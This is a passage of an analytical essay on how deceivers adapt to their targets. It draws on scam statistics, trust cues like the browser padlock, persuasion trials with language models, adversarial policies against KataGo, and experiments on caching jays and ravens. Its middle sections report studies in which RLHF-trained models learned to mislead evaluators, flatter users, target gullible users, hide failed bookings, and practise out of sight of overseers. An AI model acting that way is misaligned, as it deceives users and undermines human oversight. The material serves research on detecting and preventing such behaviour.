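With a forgetting rate of f = 0.10, the naive share settles at 43%. Doubling the rate of learning to 0.40 would still leave it at 27%, and halving the rate of forgetting to 0.05 would leave it at 33%. A population can therefore be a profitable target for decades even if the script fools each person only once, and it can fool some people twice if they forget.

The formula is crude, and these rates are illustrative. The training studies suggest that people forget much faster, at least when they learn general skills. If what people learned lasted five months on average, f would be 12/5, or 2.4 a year, and 92% of people would be naive at any time. People probably remember one notorious script for much longer than a lesson on spotting suspicious links. Many people also learn about a script without being fooled by it. If one in eight of the 4% who learn each year lost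 money, the same proportion as for the friend-in-need message, 0.5% of the population would lose money to a script each year, or 50,000 people in a country of ten million.

Newcomers needn't be young, since a person of 70 can be as new to cryptocurrency fraud as a person of 20. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 37% in a year, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Some of this must reflect their larger savings, because the figure measures money lost and not the number of victims.

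The formula also treats k as constant, but people learn about a script mainly when it is common enough to reach the news or a friend. If fraudsters use a script less, fewer people hear about it, k falls, and the naive share grows again. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen similarly lowered their defences when cuckoos became rare. A script that has stopped paying may therefore pay again later with the same wording, once enough people have forgotten it or never heard of it.

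## Copying general signs of trustworthiness

Much of what makes a scam believable does not depend on its story. People treat features such as a bank's logo, correct spelling and a professional layout as signs of reliability. These trust cues can support many different stories, so a deceiver can reuse them when one story becomes too familiar to work. Because most people rely on much the same cues, a deceiver can copy them without knowing anything about a particular target.

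Signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to study when a signal deserves belief, has a condition for a cue to stay informative. Suppose that being trusted is worth V to anyone who displays the cue, that an honest party pays h to earn it, and that a faker pays f to copy it. Honest parties display the cue and fakers don't only if

h < V < f

so faking the cue has to cost more than earning it. The theory also allows V to differ between the two. An expensive shopfront costs a jeweller and a swindler the same $50,000, but the jeweller earns the money back over ten years, while the swindler expects to leave town next month with $20,000. Customers can therefore learn something from the shopfront. If a printed backdrop that looked just as good cost $100, they would learn nothing.

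### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers displayed a small padlock beside the addresses of sites that used HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts the connection. Chrome Unboxed quotes Google's Chrome team as explaining that third parties could neither eavesdrop on the connection nor tamper with it. The padlock did not show who ran the site, so it was accurate even on a fake banking site run by a thief, because the victim's connection to that site was secure.

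HTTPS was once so rare that Internet Explorer alerted people when they were using it. Few fraudsters would have bothered with it then. Certificates later became free. Guardio, a security company, notes that the certificate provider Let's Encrypt checks only whether the applicant controls the web address. A phisher controls the address of his own fake site, so he passes this check without lying, and f is no higher than h.

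Krebs on Security (2018) reports that, according to the anti-phishing company PhishLabs, 25% of phishing sites had the browser padlock in the third quarter of 2017 and 49% had it a year later. Suppose that 80% of honest sites had it throughout (an invented figure). Seeing a padlock would then have multiplied the odds that a site was honest by 3.2 (80/25) in 2017 but by only 1.6 in 2018. Once nearly every site of either kind has a padlock, the factor is about 1 and the cue is nearly useless. Yet more than 80% of the people PhishLabs surveyed in 2017 thought the green lock meant a site was legitimate or safe.

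These figures don't show how many victims the padlock fooled. Phishers may have acquired the padlock simply because encryption was becoming standard. *It builds trust with the customers*, a survey of 1,880 people by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google, found that only 23% to 44% mentioned the padlock when judging whether a site was trustworthy, but 89% had misconceptions about its meaning.

Google announced in May 2023 that it would remove the padlock from Chrome (Chromium Blog, *An Update on the Lock Icon*). Bitdefender reports that Chrome 117 would replace it with a "tune" icon that September, and that most phishing sites were by then using HTTPS. Helme's *It's been a really long time coming* lists the Chrome team's reasons for choosing the new icon, including that it does not imply "trustworthy". The padlock had lost much of its value as a cue by 2018, but it stayed on screen for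 another five years until Google removed it.

### Rules of thumb about AI-written text and faces

People also use cues to guess whether a person wrote a text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested these cues with 4,600 participants and 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind people post on dating sites, job sites and Airbnb. Some came from real profiles, and others were generated by language models that are now several generations old. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Paying participants for correct answers didn't improve their accuracy, and neither did immediate feedback.

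Participants agreed with each other more than they would have by chance, so they were evidently using shared rules. They correctly treated nonsensical or repetitive profiles as more likely to be written by AI. But they also took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although these were more common in human writing. They took family topics and the word "I" as signs of a human author, although both were about equally common in human and AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that participants could have reached 58.8% accuracy by using only nonsense and repetition as cues.

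The researchers then trained programs to predict participants' judgments from the text of a profile. The programs were right only about 58% of the time, but this was enough to produce a set of AI-written profiles that should seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. Weak predictions of individual judgments can therefore produce a considerable advantage across many readers.

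The programs had learned which texts pass, but they do not change when a particular reader learns that family anecdotes prove nothing. This is feedback adaptation to a population of readers.

Later work on text is more encouraging about detection. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a debating experiment in which participants recognised an AI opponent about three times in four, but a human one only 52% of the time. Recognising the AI didn't obviously protect them. Participants who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, although they may have concluded that it was an AI because it argued well.

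Nightingale and Farid reported in 2022 that people judged synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones. Generative adversarial networks make such faces by training one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from photographs. The first network improves by producing images that the second misclassifies as photographs, so the process needs no human viewer. According to one explanation, described in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), synthetic faces look so real to people because they seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones.

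More recent studies give clearer support to the claim that people can't tell AI-generated faces from real ones than to the claim about trust. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) extend the first claim to faces the viewer already knows. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that being good at detecting fake faces does not make people good at detecting fake voices.

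### Does fitting the message to the person help?

If knowing the individual target matters, messages written for one person should work better than messages written for everybody. Several trials with language models have compared the two. They measure persuasion, which differs from deception because a true argument can persuade and a false one can fail to. But a deceiver, like any persuader, has to decide whether learning about each target is worth the trouble.

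Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four US political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to up to nine facts about their demographics and politics. Others read a message tailored to false facts about them, or the best general message. Averaged over the issues, the general message moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. Only the gap between the general message and the wrongly tailored one was statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a participant didn't make its messages more persuasive.

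The results varied by issue. On support for NATO, correct tailoring achieved 5.62 points and false tailoring 0.96, so the details did make a difference. But the general message achieved 8.37, which suggests that GPT-4 replaced a strong general argument with a weaker personal one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have relied on stereotypes, such as those of Democrats. Critics warned against reading too much into the result, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it doesn't show that AI can't make tailoring work.

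One debating experiment seemed to show that personal information about a participant could make GPT-4 more persuasive. Its 900 participants debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the same information.

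But this comparison mixes the effect of the information with the effect of facing GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* in September 2026 after finding a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the trial is too small to show whether the information helped GPT-4.

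Information about a person's opinions, and similar personal facts, made language models only slightly more persuasive in a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports conversations between 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, trained it on conversations labelled with such information and nine further facts, or used a program with access to all of this to choose the reply most likely to persuade. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points.

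Other changes increased persuasion more than personalisation did. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Training a program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would work best is feedback adaptation on a large scale. It added 2.32 points for openly available models, about five times as much as personalisation, but only 0.63 for companies' own models.

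Studies conflict on whether tailored messages persuade people more. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across four studies with 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles had more influence than untailored ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for tailored messages. The results may differ because personality is a better basis for tailoring than age or party, or because tailoring helps when the general message is weak and adds little to a strong one. The trials don't settle which explanation is right, but the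 largest suggests that demographic and political facts can add fairly little.

A persuader can do very well without a profile of the target. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. All the AI systems that argued about policy used the same general strategy of supplying information. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

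The AI systems' main advantage was volume. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

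However, an AI without a profile of the person can still learn about them during the conversation, because it reads each reply and can answer the objections in it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model, and part of that gain may come from responding to what the person has just revealed. These trials therefore show only that advance information about the target adds little. Experiments that hide the target's knowledge from the persuader can test more directly whether tracking the target's beliefs during a conversation matters.

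The participants also had little reason to be wary. They were taking paid surveys, and in the 2026 trial nobody told them whether their partner was human. When the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. These results are far from showing that a suspicious person can be deceived for long.

### Whether people notice false claims

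In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI to fact-check 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims didn't seem to be the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

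The 2026 trial also asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. This helps a deceiver whose conclusion is false, because there may be few true claims to support it.

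### Cues that listeners can't give up

One reply is that a cue such as the padlock loses its value as fakers copy it, so vigilant people should move on to other cues. The spam filter in the game of Dalvi and colleagues did so whenever spam copied a feature of legitimate mail. People do this too, though less completely. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held with the language model GPT-4.1. A short message that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. These people had shifted some of their vigilance from the argument to its source, but most of the effect remained. The evidence on labelling text as AI-generated is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the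 research, notes that labels can make arguments less persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which they did not.

Some cues are also much harder to abandon than others. People lose little by ignoring a padlock icon, or by no longer treating a mention of someone's children as proof that a human wrote the text. But a listener who stopped treating competence as a reason for trust would have to ignore good doctors along with bad ones.

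Suppose that of 100 advisers, 60 are honest and competent, 30 are honest but incompetent, and 10 are deceivers who sound perfectly competent. A listener who trusts everyone gets good advice 60% of the time. One who trusts only advisers who sound competent gets good advice 86% of the time, from 60 of 70 advisers. The cue is still well worth using even though every deceiver has copied it, because it screens out the incompetent. With 40 deceivers and the same number of honest advisers, it would still raise the share of good advice from 46% to 60%.

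Coherence is even harder to do without, since an incoherent message gives the listener little to evaluate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 720 messages from 24 language models on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but coherence and staying on topic appeared to account for all of their advantage. Listeners reasonably want both from any speaker, so a deceiver who supplies them doesn't have to change them as the audience grows warier.

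Language models could weaken even these cues by letting the 30 incompetent advisers sound competent too. All 100 would then sound alike, and the listener would be back at 60%. Jakesch and colleagues warn that AI-written self-descriptions may invalidate signals such as tone and writing skill. Listeners would then depend more on information that fluent writing can't provide, such as the speaker's record, motives or willingness to have their claims checked.

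Jakesch and colleagues propose that developers could instead give AI systems a recognisable "accent", so that people's intuitions about who is writing become accurate again. Signalling theory implies that this would work only if deceivers lost more than they gained by removing the accent. A fraudster who could run a model without the accent would have no reason to use one that had it.

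## How the speed of adaptation decides which side stays ahead

Coherence keeps working because listeners can't do without it, but a scam story loses its effect as it becomes familiar. The success of a deceiver that relies on such stories therefore depends on how quickly it can replace them.

Suppose that an exploit works for an average time L before the target adapts, and that the deceiver then needs an average time S to find another. The deceiver has a working exploit for this share of the time:

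L / (L + S)

If an exploit works for 10 days (L) and finding the next one takes 30 days (S), the deceiver has a working exploit 25% of the time. If S is 1 day, the share is 91%. The share depends only on the ratio of S to L, so a cuckoo lineage that takes many generations to improve its eggs can keep up with hosts that also evolve slowly. A deceiver does better if it looks for the next exploit while the current one still works. With L still at 10 days, it then has a working exploit a third of the time when S is 30 days, and all of the time when S is shorter than L.

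The formula assumes that searching doesn't affect L, but failed attempts can alert the target. If the deceiver makes 30 failed attempts for each success, and each failure shortens L by 5%, L falls from 10 days to about 2. The deceiver's share then drops from 91% to 68% when S is 1 day, and from 25% to 7% when S is 30 days. So a deceiver gains a lot by practising where the target can't see.

### A target that doesn't learn

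KataGo, a freely available program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used the copy's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

The adversary first learned to make KataGo, a Go program, pass too early, which ended the game with KataGo behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the trick failed in all 1,000 games they tested. When they trained the adversary again, it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, which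 is enough to beat the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary's moves mislead KataGo, even though a Go move isn't a statement. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost its ring of stones. The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

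KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so it was as easy to fool in the thousandth game as in the first. An attacker can reuse a working trick indefinitely, which makes even a long search worthwhile. The search for this trick took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics chip, or roughly three weeks on a hundred. A Go expert on the team then learned the trick from the adversarial program's games and, without the software's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

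KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined 32 positions per move. But after about 1,150 more chip-days of training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now examined 4,096 positions per move.

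Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that new variants of the ring beat KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained much longer against the attack. In each of nine further rounds, they trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With modest search, KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had already met, but the last adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

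Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance seems to favour attackers, but in their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. If both sides had equal hardware and the defender started retraining as soon as each attack appeared, L would be one-eighteenth of S, and the attacker would have a working exploit only about 5% of the time. The attacker has the advantage because a released version stays frozen until the next one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while the adversary is still searching.

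S also depends on how well the target generalises. The variants of the ring differ only slightly to a human player, and none is much harder to defend against than the others. KataGo had to learn each variant more or less separately, so an attacker could beat it again with a small change. A target that understood the general idea would force the attacker to find an entirely new trick.

### Training against human approval

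People do learn, but a language model can adapt to their judgement much faster. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people judge sample answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the training can reward it.

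Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

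| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, public votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, earlier judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Correctness fell 1.8 points in the version trained on public votes, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of such training. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and argued for wrong answers without contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tended to try.

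The programming result is the least surprising, because the researchers built the evaluators' habits into the reward. They found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The model could therefore practise on a stand-in for the evaluators without alerting them when it failed, as the Go adversary practised on a copy of KataGo.

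This is feedback adaptation. The model had no information about the person who would judge a particular answer, and it learned what got past evaluators in general. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the training. But the experiment compares one model before and after training, so it provides little evidence about L. The evaluators might have become harder to fool with practice.

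Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained similarly small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and the background notes on those users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others proper advice. It also responded differently to two nearly identical users who differed only in their described character.

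This goes beyond what Wen and colleagues found, since the output depends on the individual user. But it depends on how easily the user is swayed, not on what the user knows, so it is not knowledge tracking. In another setting, the model inferred users' political opinions from their questions and agreed with those opinions, which is the thin kind of knowledge tracking that sycophancy involves. Neither setting required the model to track suspicion, because it had only one turn with each user.

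Targeting can also make L longer, because users who aren't targeted have nothing to complain about. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings but not in others. In a booking setting, the filter stopped the model from telling users that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

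Simulated users are weak evidence about real people, but later work suggests that the incentive is real. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave favourable ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them, at least in the short term. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a better answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how preference data can bias the reward model and then the trained model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". This was crude enough to make the news, but flattery aimed at one user in fifty might not have been.

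### How quickly people catch on

People can learn fast when they see the result of trusting someone. In an experiment reported in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a program predicted whether each person would like a song, and the person then heard it. By their first rating, after ten songs, people's trust already reflected the program's accuracy.

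Deliberate deception can also lose its effect quickly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten quiz questions while chatting with a partner who pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade. When the partner pushed the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human, though some would have chosen it anyway. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not.

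L may be only a few exchanges when a persuader deals repeatedly with the same person and that person can tell when the advice was bad. Evaluators who never find out which answers were wrong have much less information to learn from.

### What slows the deceiver down

The deceiver also needs feedback, and real people supply it slowly and unclearly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company released eight new models between July 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks, and compared each with the previous baseline in a seven-day trial on users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. Engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, not whether it deceives them, but the release schedule gives a rough idea of how long a round of learning from real users takes. Even with millions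 of conversations, Nie and colleagues found signals such as emoji reactions so noisy that they relied mainly on trained annotators. If users took a week to see through each new deceptive habit, and the company then took five weeks to release a model with another, the deception would work about 17% of the time.

Practising on a stand-in is quicker, but tricks that work on it may fail against the real target. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. A reward model also copies people's judgments imperfectly, so some tricks that fool it will look absurd to them. In Wen and colleagues' study, however, the tricks did carry over to people, which is worrying.

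L also depends on how knowledge spreads. If a deceiver uses the same trick on many people, the first person to notice can warn the rest, and the Dutch fraud survey suggests this happens with scams. Institutions and automated defences can respond even faster. Months of phishing lessons barely changed how often hospital staff clicked on fake emails, but browsers can block a phishing page for everybody within hours of its first victim. Spreading knowledge helps less against a deceiver that treats each person differently, because a warning about one trick may not fit the next person's case.

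Defenders can also automate their search. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models wrote programs to attack and defend Gandalf, a puzzle in which the attacker tries to extract a password from a guarded chatbot. Within ten attempts, the models had written defences that stopped every attacker tested. The defences also had to answer harmless questions, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. One suggested reason is that fixing a loophole is easier than finding one. But these attackers did not adapt to the new defences, just as the old Go adversary did not adapt to KataGo's retraining, and a newly trained attacker is a harder test.

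### Measuring who is faster

To settle which side adapts faster, researchers would need to measure L and S for the same deceiver and the same people. They could repeat the nine-round Go experiment with human evaluators in KataGo's place. In each round, the evaluators would judge a model's answers, learn which ones were wrong and discuss what had fooled them. The developers would then retrain the model on the new judgements.

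In each round, researchers should measure how many judgements the evaluators need before they stop accepting a given kind of wrong answer, and how many the model needs to find another kind that they accept. If the second number rises from round to round, the model is running out of tricks. If it stays low, the evaluators are learning to spot individual tricks but not what the tricks have in common. Some groups of evaluators should pool what they learn while others work alone, and some models should practise only on the evaluators, so that failed attempts can alert them. Wen and colleagues' experiment covers the first half of one such round.

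## What birds that hide food know about their watchers

Cuckoos, phishers and the program that beat KataGo all improved by failing many times, and failures can alert a target. A deceiver that tracked what each target had seen would need fewer failures, because it could tell which targets could detect the deception. The best evidence of such tracking in animals comes from corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays.

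Many corvids hide spare food to eat later, a habit called caching, and steal food that other birds have hidden. A jay that sees another bird bury a nut remembers the place and can raid it once the owner has gone. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) lists the precautions that ravens take: they hide food behind obstacles, finish quickly, wait for competitors to leave, and keep away from their caches while competitors are nearby. *Social cognition by food-caching corvids* (Clayton, Dally and Emery, 2007) reports that western scrub jays also move food after a watcher has gone.

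When a bird moves, unseen, food that a rival watched it bury, the rival's memory of the location becomes false. The original burial misleads the rival, though it was an honest signal when the rival saw it. The experimenter in a false-belief task does the same thing to a character by moving an object while the character is away.

### Thieves that move their food

In a 2001 experiment that Bugnyar and colleagues call a landmark, Emery and Clayton gave scrub jays wax worms and a sand-filled ice-cube tray to bury them in. Another jay either watched from the next cage or sat behind a towel that blocked its view. Three hours later, the first jay got the tray back in private, along with a new tray. It could then eat the worms or bury them again.

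There were 21 jays in three groups of seven, and the groups differed in what they had done in an earlier study. These are the average shares of recovered worms that they buried again:

| Earlier experience | After a rival had watched | After hiding in private |
|---|---|---|
| Had watched other jays hide food and then stolen it | 44% | 6% |
| Had stolen food without seeing where it went | 44% | 9% |
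| Had watched but never stolen | 10% | 6% |

The small difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Jays that had been thieves mostly chose new sites when a rival had watched them. A repeat with the first group gave 28% and 8%. The same birds also filled one tray in front of a rival and another in private, back to back, and later got both trays back together. They re-buried 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4% of those from the private one, so they weren't just generally nervous.

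Emery and Clayton suggested that the jays used their own experience of stealing to anticipate theft. Seven birds per group is a small sample for that claim, and there may be a simpler explanation. A bird in the next cage ordinarily can't reach the worms, and perhaps only jays that had robbed a tray had learned that people move trays between cages.

Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006) then tested whether the jays remember who was watching. *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals* reports that the jays re-buried more food after a dominant bird had watched than after a subordinate one, which makes sense because a storer can defend its caches against a subordinate. They also remembered which individual had watched them make particular caches, and changed what they re-buried accordingly. A thief that knows where the food is might give itself away by staring at it, but the researchers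 found no evidence that the watcher's behaviour prompted these changes.

### The same behaviour without mind-reading

One explanation is that the jay infers that a rival that saw it bury food knows where the food is and will therefore steal it. But the jay can only tell that the rival saw the burial from things it can observe, such as where the rival was and which way it faced, and these already predict theft. A jay that had learned to move its food whenever another bird had been facing the spot would behave the same way without reasoning about what the rival knows.

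The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has made this objection for years, at first about chimpanzees. *Chimpanzee minds* argues that crediting them with ideas about mental states adds no explanatory power, and that more experiments of the same type won't help. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, extended this doubt to other animals. According to *After 150 years of watching*, they think scrub jays have simply learned to re-bury food when another bird watches.

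*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an experiment in which Povinelli and colleagues trained chimpanzees to take advice about hidden food from a person who had been in the room when somebody hid it, and to ignore a person who hadn't. Two chimpanzees learned this. The researchers then kept both people in the room but put a bag over one person's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the person without the bag, but they chose at random in the first five. They had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test, rather than understanding that the bag kept the person from seeing.

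Defenders of mind-reading can argue that it is simpler than a set of separate rules. Suppose a jay can recognize six situations in which a rival has seen a cache, and has five ways to protect the cache. Linking each situation directly to each response would take 6 × 5 = 30 rules. If every situation instead feeds one internal state that triggers the responses, the jay needs only 6 + 5 = 11 links. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed this sort of internal state as the mark of mind-reading. This predicts that a jay that learns a seventh sign will immediately use all five responses.

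Heyes objects that simple learning can also carry over to a new sign, either because it resembles an old one or because the animal has met the two together. Another difficulty is that the internal state could equally well mean "the rival knows about this cache" or "this cache isn't safe". The jay would behave the same way in both cases unless the danger depended on which rival was around.

She also criticises the sceptics because anyone can invent a behaviour rule to fit a result after seeing it. An explanation that could fit any result gains little support from fitting this one.

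### A simulated jay under stress

Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, tried to explain re-caching without a long list of rules. They simulated a jay with a fallible memory and one learned preference, for hiding food far from other birds. A watcher causes the simulated jay stress, and stress makes it bury more, including moving food it has only just buried, so it ends the session remembering many sites that are now empty. Hours later, alone with the tray, it searches some of these sites, finds nothing, and becomes more stressed with each failure, which makes it start re-burying food.

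The simulated jay re-buried more food after a rival had watched, and more still after a dominant one had, though it had no memory of any watcher. It also moved a larger share of the food from the tray nearer the rival, where it had stored less and so failed more often when it searched. Van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned three settings to match the real birds, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, although the results depended only mildly on the exact values. They claimed only that mind-reading isn't needed to explain these experiments.

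The simulation makes predictions, which is its advantage over a list of rules. If it is right, real jays should already move food around while the rival is watching, and should start re-burying in private only after several failed searches. They should re-bury more from emptier trays. Any stress, even stress unrelated to other birds, should trigger re-burying.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested with eight jays whether stress could explain re-caching. The birds buried about 14 peanuts each on average, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. The jays then got back the emptied tray, along with a new tray and 40 more peanuts. They buried no more than they did when the returned tray had never held food. They had noticed the loss, since they put fewer peanuts in the emptied tray.

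In another test, each jay hid peanut halves in a single tray during two sessions five minutes apart, one with a watcher and one without. It later moved more of the peanuts it had hidden in front of the watcher. A stressed bird with a muddled memory has no reason to pick those out from the ones beside them. (The watched peanuts always carried one pattern of pinpricks and the private ones another, so a fussy critic could blame the pattern.)

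The title of Thom and Clayton's paper is too strong. They tested one prediction of four, and they didn't count how often the jays moved food during the first session, when the trouble begins in the simulation. Still, their results make the stress account look much less likely. A simple rule such as "move whatever you buried in front of another bird" is consistent with the results of both their tests.

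### Ravens and the peephole

To test whether a bird that stores food does more than follow rules about gaze, an experimenter needs a situation in which a rival might be able to see but the bird has no present or remembered gaze to respond to. Heyes had proposed letting chimpanzees try on two pairs of goggles of different colours, one see-through and one opaque, and then meet others wearing them. The chimpanzees could work out which wearers could see only from their own experience of looking through the goggles. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* explains how Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the idea for ravens, using peepholes.

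In one experiment, ravens hid food in one of two adjoining rooms. When the window between the rooms was open, other ravens could watch. When it was covered, the raven hiding food could only hear them. Nine ravens then individually learned to look through a small hole in the cover, watch a person hide cheese next door, and go round to find it. A tenth was too scared of the holes to continue.

In the test, the researchers covered the windows, opened one peephole and played recorded raven sounds from the empty room. The ravens finished their caches faster than they had with everything closed and went back less often to improve them, and both differences were statistically significant. They had taken the same precautions when other ravens could watch through the open window. Their behaviour didn't differ significantly between the peephole and open-window conditions, but a test of nine birds could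 easily miss a real difference, and the difference in speed was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08).

No raven had ever seen another raven use a peephole, so a rule about gaze can't explain the result. The sounds alone don't explain it well either, because strange noises should make a raven cautious about everything, but these ravens went on hiding food and looking over their caches as usual.

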